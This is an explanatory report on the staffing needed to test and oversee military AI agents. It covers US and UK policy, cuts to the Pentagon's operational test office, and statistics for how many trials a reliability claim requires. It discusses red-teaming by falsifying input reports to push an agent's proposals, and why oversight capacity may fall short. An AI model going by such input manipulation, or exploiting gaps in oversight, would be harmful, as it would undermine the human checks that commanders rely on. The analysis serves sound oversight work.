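# How many people it takes to test and oversee military AI systems

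## What do people do in the testing of a military AI system?

Armed forces test equipment before they rely on it and throughout its service. *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a January 2026 policy paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines the activity as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. The evidence helps the military understand a system, improve it, and assure itself that the system is safe and fit for purpose. Armed forces now also test artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of image classifiers, planning aids and, most recently, software agents, which pursue a goal in a series of steps, using other software along the way.

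*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that helps a headquarters move its units around. The tool tracks the status, readiness and availability of units across a theatre of operations, queries logistics feeds and reporting systems on its own, and proposes new assignments to the commander without waiting for a request. Militaries are already buying fairly similar tools. In June 2026, according to the paper, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

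Suppose the tool makes two proposals. One would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other would remove the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins, leaving the attacking force without cover when it is most exposed. The tool's data records both as a unit changing its task, so a tester who sorts cases by type might sample only one of them, and someone who understands the operation has to tell them apart.

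### Testing, evaluation and assurance

Richard and colleagues use "testing" to mean generating data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Testers give the system a situation and record what it proposes. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria, as when an experienced planner decides whether a proposal was sound. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

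Developmental testing takes place alongside the engineering. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists its purposes as characterising performance and risk and informing both the engineers and the managers who run the acquisition. A developmental tester of the reallocation tool would check whether it reads a logistics feed correctly, how often it proposes a unit already committed elsewhere, and whether a trivial change in a status report alters its answer.

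Operational testing checks whether a system works when its intended users operate it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. Ordinary staff officers with the usual training would run the tool during an exercise in which reports arrive late and communications links fail.

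American rules separate the people who run operational tests from the people who build the systems. According to a historical account by the National Academies, in 1971 the Deputy Secretary of Defense directed the armed services to assign this work to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the work, is by law independent of the officials responsible for acquisition and may only advise on developmental testing. On major programmes, the U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. These rules guard against biased results, but they also shrink the pool of possible testers by excluding the developer's staff, who know the system best.

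The boundary between the two kinds of testing is less clear for AI than the law suggests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found no clear line between them, partly because developers build and release AI software in small increments and some fielded systems continue to learn. A programme still needs both engineers and typical users, because an engineer can't stand in for a typical user even when the test takes place earlier.

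The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational testing of AI. It requires testers to evaluate both the AI model and the human-machine team, meaning the AI system and its operators as one unit. As issued in December 2024, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures are more mature. A reallocation tool built on a language model would therefore fall outside the manual, although it would need human testers at least as much.

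All this work is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a fielded system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Richard and colleagues break assurance into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the tool, one claim might be that it never proposes to strip the cover from an attack without warning the commander. The evidence would be trials in which it had the chance to do so. The argument would have to explain why the tool's behaviour in an exercise is a guide to its behaviour in a war. Richard and colleagues find this inference to be the greatest weakness in assurance for AI agents. Testers can produce enough results to meet every procedural requirement without examining it.

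### Four kinds of human work

Test participants are officers who operate the system during an exercise. They read the tool's proposals and accept some and refuse others, and their behaviour is part of what the test measures. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Richard and colleagues also recommend that the military record each refusal and the reason for it, because approval rates rise both when a tool becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Participants are scarce because they must resemble the eventual users. Qualified officers have to leave their regular posts for each day of a trial, and once they have seen a scenario, they can't come to it fresh again.

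Graders judge the system's outputs. For an image classifier, they can do much of this work in advance by labelling each picture as a military truck or a civilian one, and software then does the scoring. A proposal to move a unit has no predetermined correct answer to score against. Software engineers call the difficulty of saying what correct behaviour would have been the test oracle problem. An agent can also reach a good final answer by a bad route, such as using the wrong database or taking steps in the wrong order. Reviewing every step catches more of these failures, but Richard and colleagues list the cost and scale of the labelling as the main limitation of this approach.

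The law of armed conflict makes grading even harder for a tool that recommends targets. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that no simple accuracy score can show whether a system respects proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A grader has to judge whether the system consistently favours the option that achieves the objective with the least collateral damage, and whether it advises against a strike when it should. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops such evaluations, so he has an interest in the demand for them, but the difficulty he describes is real enough. Graders need legal or operational experience to make these judgments, and time to consider each case.

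Red-teamers deliberately look for failures. The Department of Defense guidebook explains why ordinary test plans miss some of them. A standard statistical design tests selected points and interpolates between them, assuming that behaviour changes smoothly. Machine-learning models often break that assumption, because a very small change in the input can flip the output, and no theory predicts where. Average and worst-case performance therefore need separate tests. Worst-case testing is sequential, because the result of each attempt shapes the next. A red-teamer might falsify one fuel report, see that the tool becomes less certain about the screening unit, then falsify a second report to push it further.

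This work is hard to divide among many people. It also has no natural end, because finding no problems does not prove that none exist. The guidebook mentions software that automates part of the search if the programme has an accredited simulation to run it in. Testers need to understand both machine learning and military operations. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had not developed a service-wide cadre of AI experts.

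Officials review the evidence and decide whether it is enough. By statute, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors and reviews all operational testing in the department. Under the manual, the same office must give approval before a system on its oversight list can depart from the procedures, while another part of the Pentagon approves the developmental test strategies of certain large programmes. Autonomous weapons also go before a special review panel. Before formal development begins, the panel must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risk to non-targets, and that the test plans are adequate. A second review before fielding examines whether the testing was adequate and complete. Authority limits this work more than skill does. A programme can hire more graders, but only a few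 offices can carry out these reviews, so each extra system adds to their workload.

### Why testers cannot take the people out

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a session at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in Seoul, that discussed the mismatch between these people and the machines they test. Testing AI typically relies on massive numbers of tests because militaries use it in such complex situations. Human users are not available in such numbers: "one might at best get tens of test participants for most systems."

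Testing the algorithm alone, many thousands of times, would let the officers stay at their posts, but it would not show how well people work with the algorithm. In the session report's example, an algorithm that is 95% reliable, but whose mistakes people struggle to correct, may do worse in use than a 90% reliable one that works well with its operators.

Some invented figures show how. Let *e* be the share of the tool's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that officers catch and correct, and *w* the share of right proposals that they mistakenly overturn. If every mistaken overturning counts as a failure, the failure rate of the team is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. For 1,000 proposals from each of two tools:

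| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the algorithm | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong proposals | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that officers catch | 10 (20%) | 70 (70%) |
| Wrong proposals that get through | 40 | 30 |
| Right proposals that officers overturn | 19 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| Failures in use | 59 | 39 |

Tool A has the better algorithm but the worse record. Its officers do slightly more harm than good, with 59 failures when they are involved and 50 when they are not. Testing the algorithm alone measures only *e*. The other two quantities can be measured only when people use the tool, and Helmer and colleagues warn that testers generally neglect both. They say that many military systems rely on the assumption that a human will step in to fix machine errors, but that the testing community does not effectively test this assumption and often does not consider the chance that a human will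 cancel a correct choice. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the related point that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

To replace the officers with simulated ones, testers would need a model of human behaviour that they had reason to trust. According to the session report, effective modelling and simulation was highly desirable in 2024 but not yet achievable in any validated way.

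Testing with few participants also gives testers few chances to see whether people catch the tool's errors. If thirty officers each judge twenty of Tool A's proposals, they judge 600 in total, of which about thirty are wrong. Testers can measure how well officers catch errors only from those thirty cases. They can plant more errors, but then the tool fails more often than the real one does, and participants may watch it more closely.

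The session report gives the opinions of five experts from American, British, Australian and Singaporean institutions, who ran no experiment. "Tens" is an informed estimate not based on a survey of test programmes, the comparison of 95% with 90% is an illustration, and the report does not say how many staff a programme should have. Helmer added that the basic needs of testing are much the same as for older systems and that AI may only make existing problems worse. The audience, about a fifth of whom worked mainly in testing, did not agree on what the task involves. Most agreed that human-centred testing means trying systems with operators in the intended context before use, but more rejected than accepted measuring human performance as part of it. It hardly takes an experiment to show that the number of people does not grow as the number of test runs does, but it would take one to establish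 how severe the shortage is and in which role.

### Reviewer hours and the demand for them

Testing throughput is the number of trials that a programme can run and judge in a given time. At its simplest, it is the number of reviewer hours available divided by the hours that each judged trial takes. Ten graders who each work thirty hours a week and spend half an hour on each of the tool's proposals can judge 600 proposals a week, or 300 if every proposal needs two independent opinions. A faster computer might generate a million proposals in the same week, but it would not increase the number that the graders can judge.

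The number of trials a programme can complete is roughly the hours available divided by the hours each trial takes, though a full staffing formula has more terms. The hours available depend on the size of the test workforce, and the hours per trial depend on how hard the judgement is. Each of the four kinds of work has its own ratio, so spare graders do not help a programme that is waiting for participants or for a signature.

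The demand for testing is the product of three quantities: the number of systems, the number of versions of each, and the number of trials each version needs. Doubling all three therefore makes eight times the work. The number of systems grows as more commands and more functions acquire AI. The number of versions may grow faster. The Ministry of Defence expects that software-defined or highly automated systems may need updates within minutes and hours, and it lists among its risks that constant development could exceed the test capacity it has access to. Richard and colleagues point out that the behaviour of an agent that keeps a memory can change even between releases, without a new version number. The number of trials per version depends on how strong a statistical claim the programme wants to make and on how erratic the system is. A tool that can give different answers to the same question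 needs more than one trial of each question.

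## How much testing is demanded, and how many people are there to do it?

In the United States, the numbers of military AI systems and of versions of each are likely to grow quickly. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It commits the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to becoming an "AI-first" force. Hegseth orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to arrange with suppliers that the newest models can reach users within 30 days of their public release. He also makes this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

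The 30 days have to cover delivery, integration, security approval and any testing. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every three months, and a headquarters tool built on it needs eight weeks of exercises and grading. Staff officers would start using each new model about four weeks before the testers finished testing it. A team responsible for two such tools would have sixteen weeks of work every thirteen weeks, and would fall further behind with each release unless it could reuse some earlier results.

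The memo also adds systems. It starts seven lead projects:

- Swarm Forge, for new ways of fighting with and against AI
- Agent Network, for battle management and decision support
- Ender's Foundry, for simulation
- Open Arsenal, for turning technical intelligence into weapons faster
- Project Grant, for deterrence
- GenAI.mil, which is meant to put commercial AI models in the hands of three million civilian and military personnel
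- Enterprise Agents, for office work

Each project had six months to hold its first demonstration with the users who would take it over. Every military department, combatant command, defence agency and field activity also had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow soon after. The department has several dozen such bodies, so the order implies roughly a hundred more projects.

Hegseth sets no target for hiring testers, but he tells the department to use special pay and hiring powers to recruit for AI roles. He wants to measure success by how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and what they do for the mission, with feedback from operators "within days not years". He lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". This could mean obstacles that hold up testing or testing rules that hold up fielding. The same sentence ends with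 policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he probably means at least some testing rules.

A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. It cannot waive the operational testing that the U.S. Code requires for major programmes. It could in principle waive the department's procedures for testing AI, including the requirement to evaluate the human-machine team, because they come from the department's own manual.

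### Agents and users

Of the lead projects, Agent Network most resembles the hypothetical tool for moving units around a theatre. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The project builds on Palantir's command-and-control software and on technology for coordinating AI agents from Lumbra, a newer company. Officials promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and say the system does not select or strike targets on its own. The announcement does not give the number of agents, users or trials, or name the organisation that will run the tests.

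Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported the launch and continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. Much of the testing may not have happened yet. CDAO's website describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and deploys the first targeting agents within the first year. The office has since changed its name, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported in November that its mission and existing programmes would continue.

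More figures exist for GenAI.mil, though they measure different things. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at the launch in December 2025. About nine months after the launch, ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reported that just over 1.7 million different people had ever used the platform, so it is doubtful that 1.5 million were using it every day in June. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the highest figure, in late September.

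These numbers are a poor guide to the testing load, because two million people using one model for the same task require no more trials than two thousand would. The load grows when people put the model to new uses, which the department now encourages. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* reported that Google was introducing agents across the workforce, starting on unclassified networks. According to *Google Gives AI Agents to the Pentagon*, Mehr News Agency's Persian summary of a report by the technology site Engadget, the package included eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarising meeting notes. Personnel could also build their own by describing them in ordinary language.

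Claw Times, a website of doubtful reliability, claims that 103,000 agents were built in five weeks. That figure needs to be confirmed before anyone plans around it. Most home-made agents probably do office work that would never need an operational test, but someone still has to identify the ones that do need it.

Mehr News Agency also relays that 1.2 million of the department's employees used GenAI.mil between December 2025 and March 2026, and that about 26,000 people completed AI training in the same period. If those figures are right, a typical user in March had no such training, and an operational test with trained volunteers would probably have made the human-machine team look better than it was.

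### The test workforce

The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (2025) puts the test and evaluation workforce at nearly 10,000 people in August 2025. About 80% are civilians, and the Air Force has the largest share. The figure covers government employees and service members whose jobs are in the acquisition system. It excludes contractors and the staff officers who leave their posts for a few days to take part in a trial.

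The number of the 10,000 who can test AI is unknown. Engineers are the largest civilian group, followed by mathematicians and statisticians, then administrative staff, who outnumber information technology specialists. The job has no general degree requirement, though particular occupations may have one. New members have three or five years, depending on the level of their post, to earn a certificate in testing. The department is also preparing specialist credentials to supplement the certificate. By July 2025 it had released one, in statistical test methods, and was planning, designing or developing another sixteen.

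Soon after the Pentagon set up the CDAO, its chief of test and evaluation, Jon Elliott, was already describing a shortage of people who know both testing and AI. In FedScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, he said that the department had always been short of testers, and that requiring AI expertise as well made the posts very hard to fill. He thought the department could either teach AI specialists how the military tests things or teach military testers how neural networks work. The testers would have to unlearn some habits. Driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track shows how reliable the truck is, he said, but the method does not work for an autonomous vehicle.

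The department has about 200 people who can test AI if they make up 2% of the workforce, and about 2,000 if they make up 20%. Any estimate of how much AI testing the department can do is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

The total may also have fallen since the summer of 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, found that officials in parts of the department reported strained capacity after the civilian job cuts that began in January 2025. GAO gives no separate figure for testers, but four-fifths of the testing workforce is civilian, so the cuts could have reduced it. In a separate review in December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted practices such as involving testers early. Testers who join late have less time to plan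 and are less likely to get a system changed before its operational test.

### Who runs the tests and who checks them

The armed services run most of the operational tests. The Navy, for instance, has a single independent command for them. DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* describes it as responsible for evaluating aircraft, ships, submarines, command systems and space systems. An organisation like this finds the ships and crews, stages the trial and writes the first evaluation.

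The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reviews and approves the test plan for each programme on its oversight list, confirms that the service carried out the planned tests, and evaluates the results, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The law puts the largest programmes on the list, and the office can add others. Cutting the office's staff reduces the number of programmes that get a second, independent review, or the care that goes into each review, but it does not directly reduce the number of trials that the Navy can run.

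On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 30 civilian posts. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave the department seven days to notify everyone else that their jobs were ending. It also put the senior civilian leaders on leave and ended the work of the office's support contractors.

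Published accounts disagree about the size of the cut because they start from different staff counts. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gave the staff as 94 before the cut (82 civilians and 12 military personnel) and as 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and a senior leader after it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) counts only authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* adds that 106 of the 126 authorised civilian posts were filled at the time.

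| What the figure counts | Before the order | Under the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff, as the press reported in May 2025 | 94 | 46 | 51% |

The table shows 82 civilians on the staff but 106 filled civilian posts, and these numbers should match. The two counts may come from different dates, but neither source explains the gap.

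The office has since regained some of its posts. Military Times (2026) reports that it had 45 civilian posts by September 2025, and GAO gives the same total for January 2026. The recovery is uneven across units. The cyber assessment unit had nine posts in January, down from ten before the order, while the land warfare unit had five, down from nineteen. GAO's unit figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because they leave out units that the office later abolished.

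Military Times reports that one of the two abolished directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. AI work seems to fit that description, but the published accounts do not show who in the office did it.

### A shorter list and a heavier load

The oversight list shrank along with the staff. It held between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. POGO gives lower figures, 251 and 152, because it counts only the programmes that the office had marked for operational testing. Some programmes are on the list only for live-fire testing, which examines how lethal a weapon is or how well it survives attack. The Army's new rifle became one of these when the office dropped its oversight of the rifle's operational testing.

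The job cuts do not explain the whole fall. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, the services had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided in some cases that oversight was no longer necessary. Accounts of the audit do not break down the 92 programmes by reason. Lawmakers have since asked the department what part the staff shortage played.

Each person has more to do, even with the shorter list. Before the order, there were about 2.1 programmes for every authorised civilian post. The ratio rose to 5.8 with 173 programmes and 30 posts, and is 3.8 with 45 posts, nearly twice the original. Those who review programmes have a higher load than this, because the posts include administrative staff. If no programmes had been removed from the list, 45 posts would have had to cover 265 programmes, or 5.9 each.

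These reviewers, whom the office calls action officers, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. Military Times names electronic warfare as one field where expertise ran short. A ratio of programmes to posts does not account for reviewers working outside their field, who might take longer over each plan, or finish on time but miss something a specialist would have seen.

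Other parts of the reorganisation also took up time. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, held the office's test data, and when the order stopped the contract, action officers had trouble getting access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes.

The largest gap in coverage is among rapid-prototyping efforts, which the department calls the middle tier of acquisition. This route lets a service field new equipment faster by skipping many of the usual steps. By February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or about 14%, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, and action officers worry that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO's summary does not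 separate AI systems from other programmes, so the share of military AI that gets this independent check is unknown, though systems that the department wants to field quickly seem the least likely to get it.

### The case for the cuts and the case against

Hegseth defends speed in the January memo by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said that the department meant to take more risk in buying equipment to reduce the risk in operations. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in areas such as test and evaluation as operational risks. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer took a similar line in September 2026, answering calls to slow AI development by saying that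 "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Delay puts troops at a disadvantage in war, because they have to manage with an older tool while they wait for a well-tested one. Whether that is worse than using a less-tested tool depends on how often the new tool fails and how bad its failures are, and Hegseth gives no estimate of either. He may well be right about a tool that summarises meeting notes, but for one that might leave an attack without cover, the department would need test results to know which risk was greater.

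The 2025 order justifies cutting the test office with promised savings of more than $300 million a year and an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law. The department's statement, in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, presents the change as a return to the oversight role that Congress intended. A former senior defence official partly supported this view in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. The official thought equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services have robust test organisations of their own, but that a change in testing standards would be more serious. No such change seemed to be coming in May 2025, but seven months later Hegseth created a board that can waive any testing requirement not imposed by law.

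The critics' main evidence is GAO's audit. Action officers told the auditors that losing staff and expertise makes weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults or limits that no test report has recorded. In a letter of 12 August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They quoted a former Trump official who doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires of the office.

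GAO documents the heavier workload well but has not shown that it has done harm. Action officers have an interest in the size of their own office, and Military Times notes that the audit identified no fielded system with a fault that the office had missed. Such a case would be hard to find, since an undocumented shortfall stays hidden until the equipment fails in use. There is less public evidence for the department's claim of redundancy. According to the letter, by May 2026 the department had still not given Congress any analysis to justify the reorganisation.

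In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The House and Senate committees also included provisions in their versions of the bill for teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. A separate spending law gave the office 60 days to report how the reorganisation had affected its testing work, but it had not reported by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload. That analysis could show how many programmes one action officer can properly handle, which cannot be worked out from the ratios above.

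By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open them. An official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. Warren and Norcross reply that all the reports were unclassified and that the law requires a version without release restrictions.

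## How many trials does a claim about an AI system need?

The number of trials a programme needs depends on what it wants to claim. Suppose a headquarters wants to be confident that the reallocation tool makes an unacceptable proposal less than 1% of the time. Testers can't try every situation, but they can work out how many acceptable proposals in a row would make a higher failure rate hard to believe.

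### Trials without a failure

Let *p* be the chance that the tool fails in any one trial. If *p* stays the same and no trial affects another, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass ten in a row about 90% of the time, so ten clean trials are weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. It would pass 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. Testers who see 299 clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

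The same reasoning works for any failure rate *p* and any confidence level *C*. Testers want a tool that fails at rate *p* to have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides brings *n* down from the exponent:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(1 − *C*)

Dividing by ln(1 − *p*) gives the number of trials, which testers round up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

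At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by *p* when the failure rate *p* is small. The table also gives the grading time if each trial takes half an hour to judge.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials | Grader hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 15 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 30 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 150 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 14,978 |

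Ten graders who each work thirty hours a week could support the 1% claim in half a week, but the 0.01% claim would take them about 50 weeks. Accepting 80% confidence would cut the 299 trials to 161, but a tool that fails exactly 1% of the time would then pass the test one time in five instead of one in twenty.

Testers can also use the formula in reverse to find what a small test shows. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The officers in the earlier example saw about thirty wrong proposals from Tool A. Even if they had caught them all, they might still miss almost one wrong proposal in ten.

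Only trials that give the tool a chance to fail in the relevant way count towards the total. If one proposal in fifty concerns a unit that is screening an attack, testers would need about 15,000 ordinary proposals to get 299 of that kind. They can save most of this work by building exercises around screening units, but the result then describes how the tool behaves in those situations, not how often it fails overall.

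These are minimums, because a good tool can fail a trial by bad luck. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same 1% claim. Testers have to choose the plan before they start, since adding trials after a disappointing result makes it easier for a bad tool to pass. The formula also assumes that graders notice every failure.

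### Comparing two versions

When a supplier releases a new model, the headquarters may only want to know whether it is better than the old one. Showing this often takes more trials than proving a low failure rate, because both models' scores contain random error.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out a formula for the number of cases that such a comparison needs. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 95%. Testers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and they want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If each version faces its own set of cases, the formula becomes:

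*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 432

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two sets of results, and the last term is the square of the gap between the versions. The comparison needs about 430 trials per version, or 864 in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small improvements take a very large number of trials to detect. Telling 90% from 91% takes about 13,500 per version.

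Testers can reduce the number of cases they need by giving both versions the same cases and comparing the results case by case. A hard case then tends to lower both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. For example, 227 cases are enough if the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang's 2025 finding that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

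Pairing works well when graders judge the outputs of the algorithm alone, but less well for the human-machine team, because each officer can use a scenario only once. Testers could give the scenario to a different officer, but the differences between the two officers would add noise.

Frequent releases also increase the number of comparisons. A programme that makes twenty comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false result, should expect about one apparent difference even if all the versions are equally good. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, recommends correcting for every comparison made, including those the testers might prefer not to report. The correction makes each comparison stricter, so keeping the same power requires more trials.

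### Why more trials per person cannot replace more people

A programme that can find only twenty officers might ask each to do thirty trials, for a total of 600. But some officers question most proposals and others accept nearly everything, so an officer's thirtieth trial partly repeats what the first twenty-nine showed.

The within-person correlation, *r*, measures how alike one officer's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different officers, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose each result has variance *v*. The variance of the sum of *m* independent results is *mv*. If the results come from one officer, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rv*, so the variance is *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. Statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally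 informative about the average failure rate.

If 20 officers each complete 30 trials and the correlation between trials by the same officer is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 600 trials therefore provide about as much information as 88 independent trials.

| Officers | Trials each | Total trials | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 6.8 | 88 |
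| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 12.8 | 94 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 60.8 | 99 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 3.8 | 158 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 2.0 | 300 |

With twenty officers, running ten times as many trials raises the equivalent number of independent trials only from 88 to 99. No number of trials could raise it above 100, which is the number of officers divided by the correlation. With a hundred officers, the original 600 trials would be equivalent to 300 independent ones, roughly enough for the 1% claim if none of them failed. This comparison is approximate because the design effect describes averages, while the failure-free formula assumes fully independent trials.

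The correlation of 0.2 between trials by the same officer is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The 600 trials by twenty officers give as much information as 245 independent trials if the correlation is 0.05, but only as much as 39 if it is 0.5. A programme can estimate the correlation from a small pilot in which each officer does several trials.

Test cases cluster in the same way as people. Testers learn less from fifteen versions of one river crossing than from fifteen different operations. Miller measured this effect in existing AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, was three times the simple calculation's result, so each question gave about a ninth as much information as an independent one. In another reading test,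 the correction was only 10%, so testers can't assume that all clustering is equally serious.

Running the tool repeatedly on the same case has limited value. In one of Miller's worked examples, collecting two answers to each question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only adding new questions can reduce it.

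Evaluators often overlook these problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported error is half the true one, the test is only as precise as a properly analysed test a quarter of its size.

More elaborate statistical models can allow for clustering when testers compare several systems at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a model may assume that all clusters are equally repetitive when they aren't. Officers could easily differ in this way, because some are more consistent than others. Better analysis would show how uncertain the result is, but the programme would still need more officers to reduce that uncertainty.

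### Very low failure rates

For some claims, no realistic number of testers would be enough. Showing that the tool fails less than once in a million proposals would take about three million trials without a failure, and the ten graders would need 96 years to grade them.

Software engineers reached this limit long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers would wait over a million years for that failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and a single failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

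Faster testing helps only with unusually slow systems. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait in Butler and Finelli's example falls to 1.32 years, enough time for about 417 million inputs. But they point out that testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the software. If each answer took half an hour to judge, the ten graders would need more than 13,000 years.

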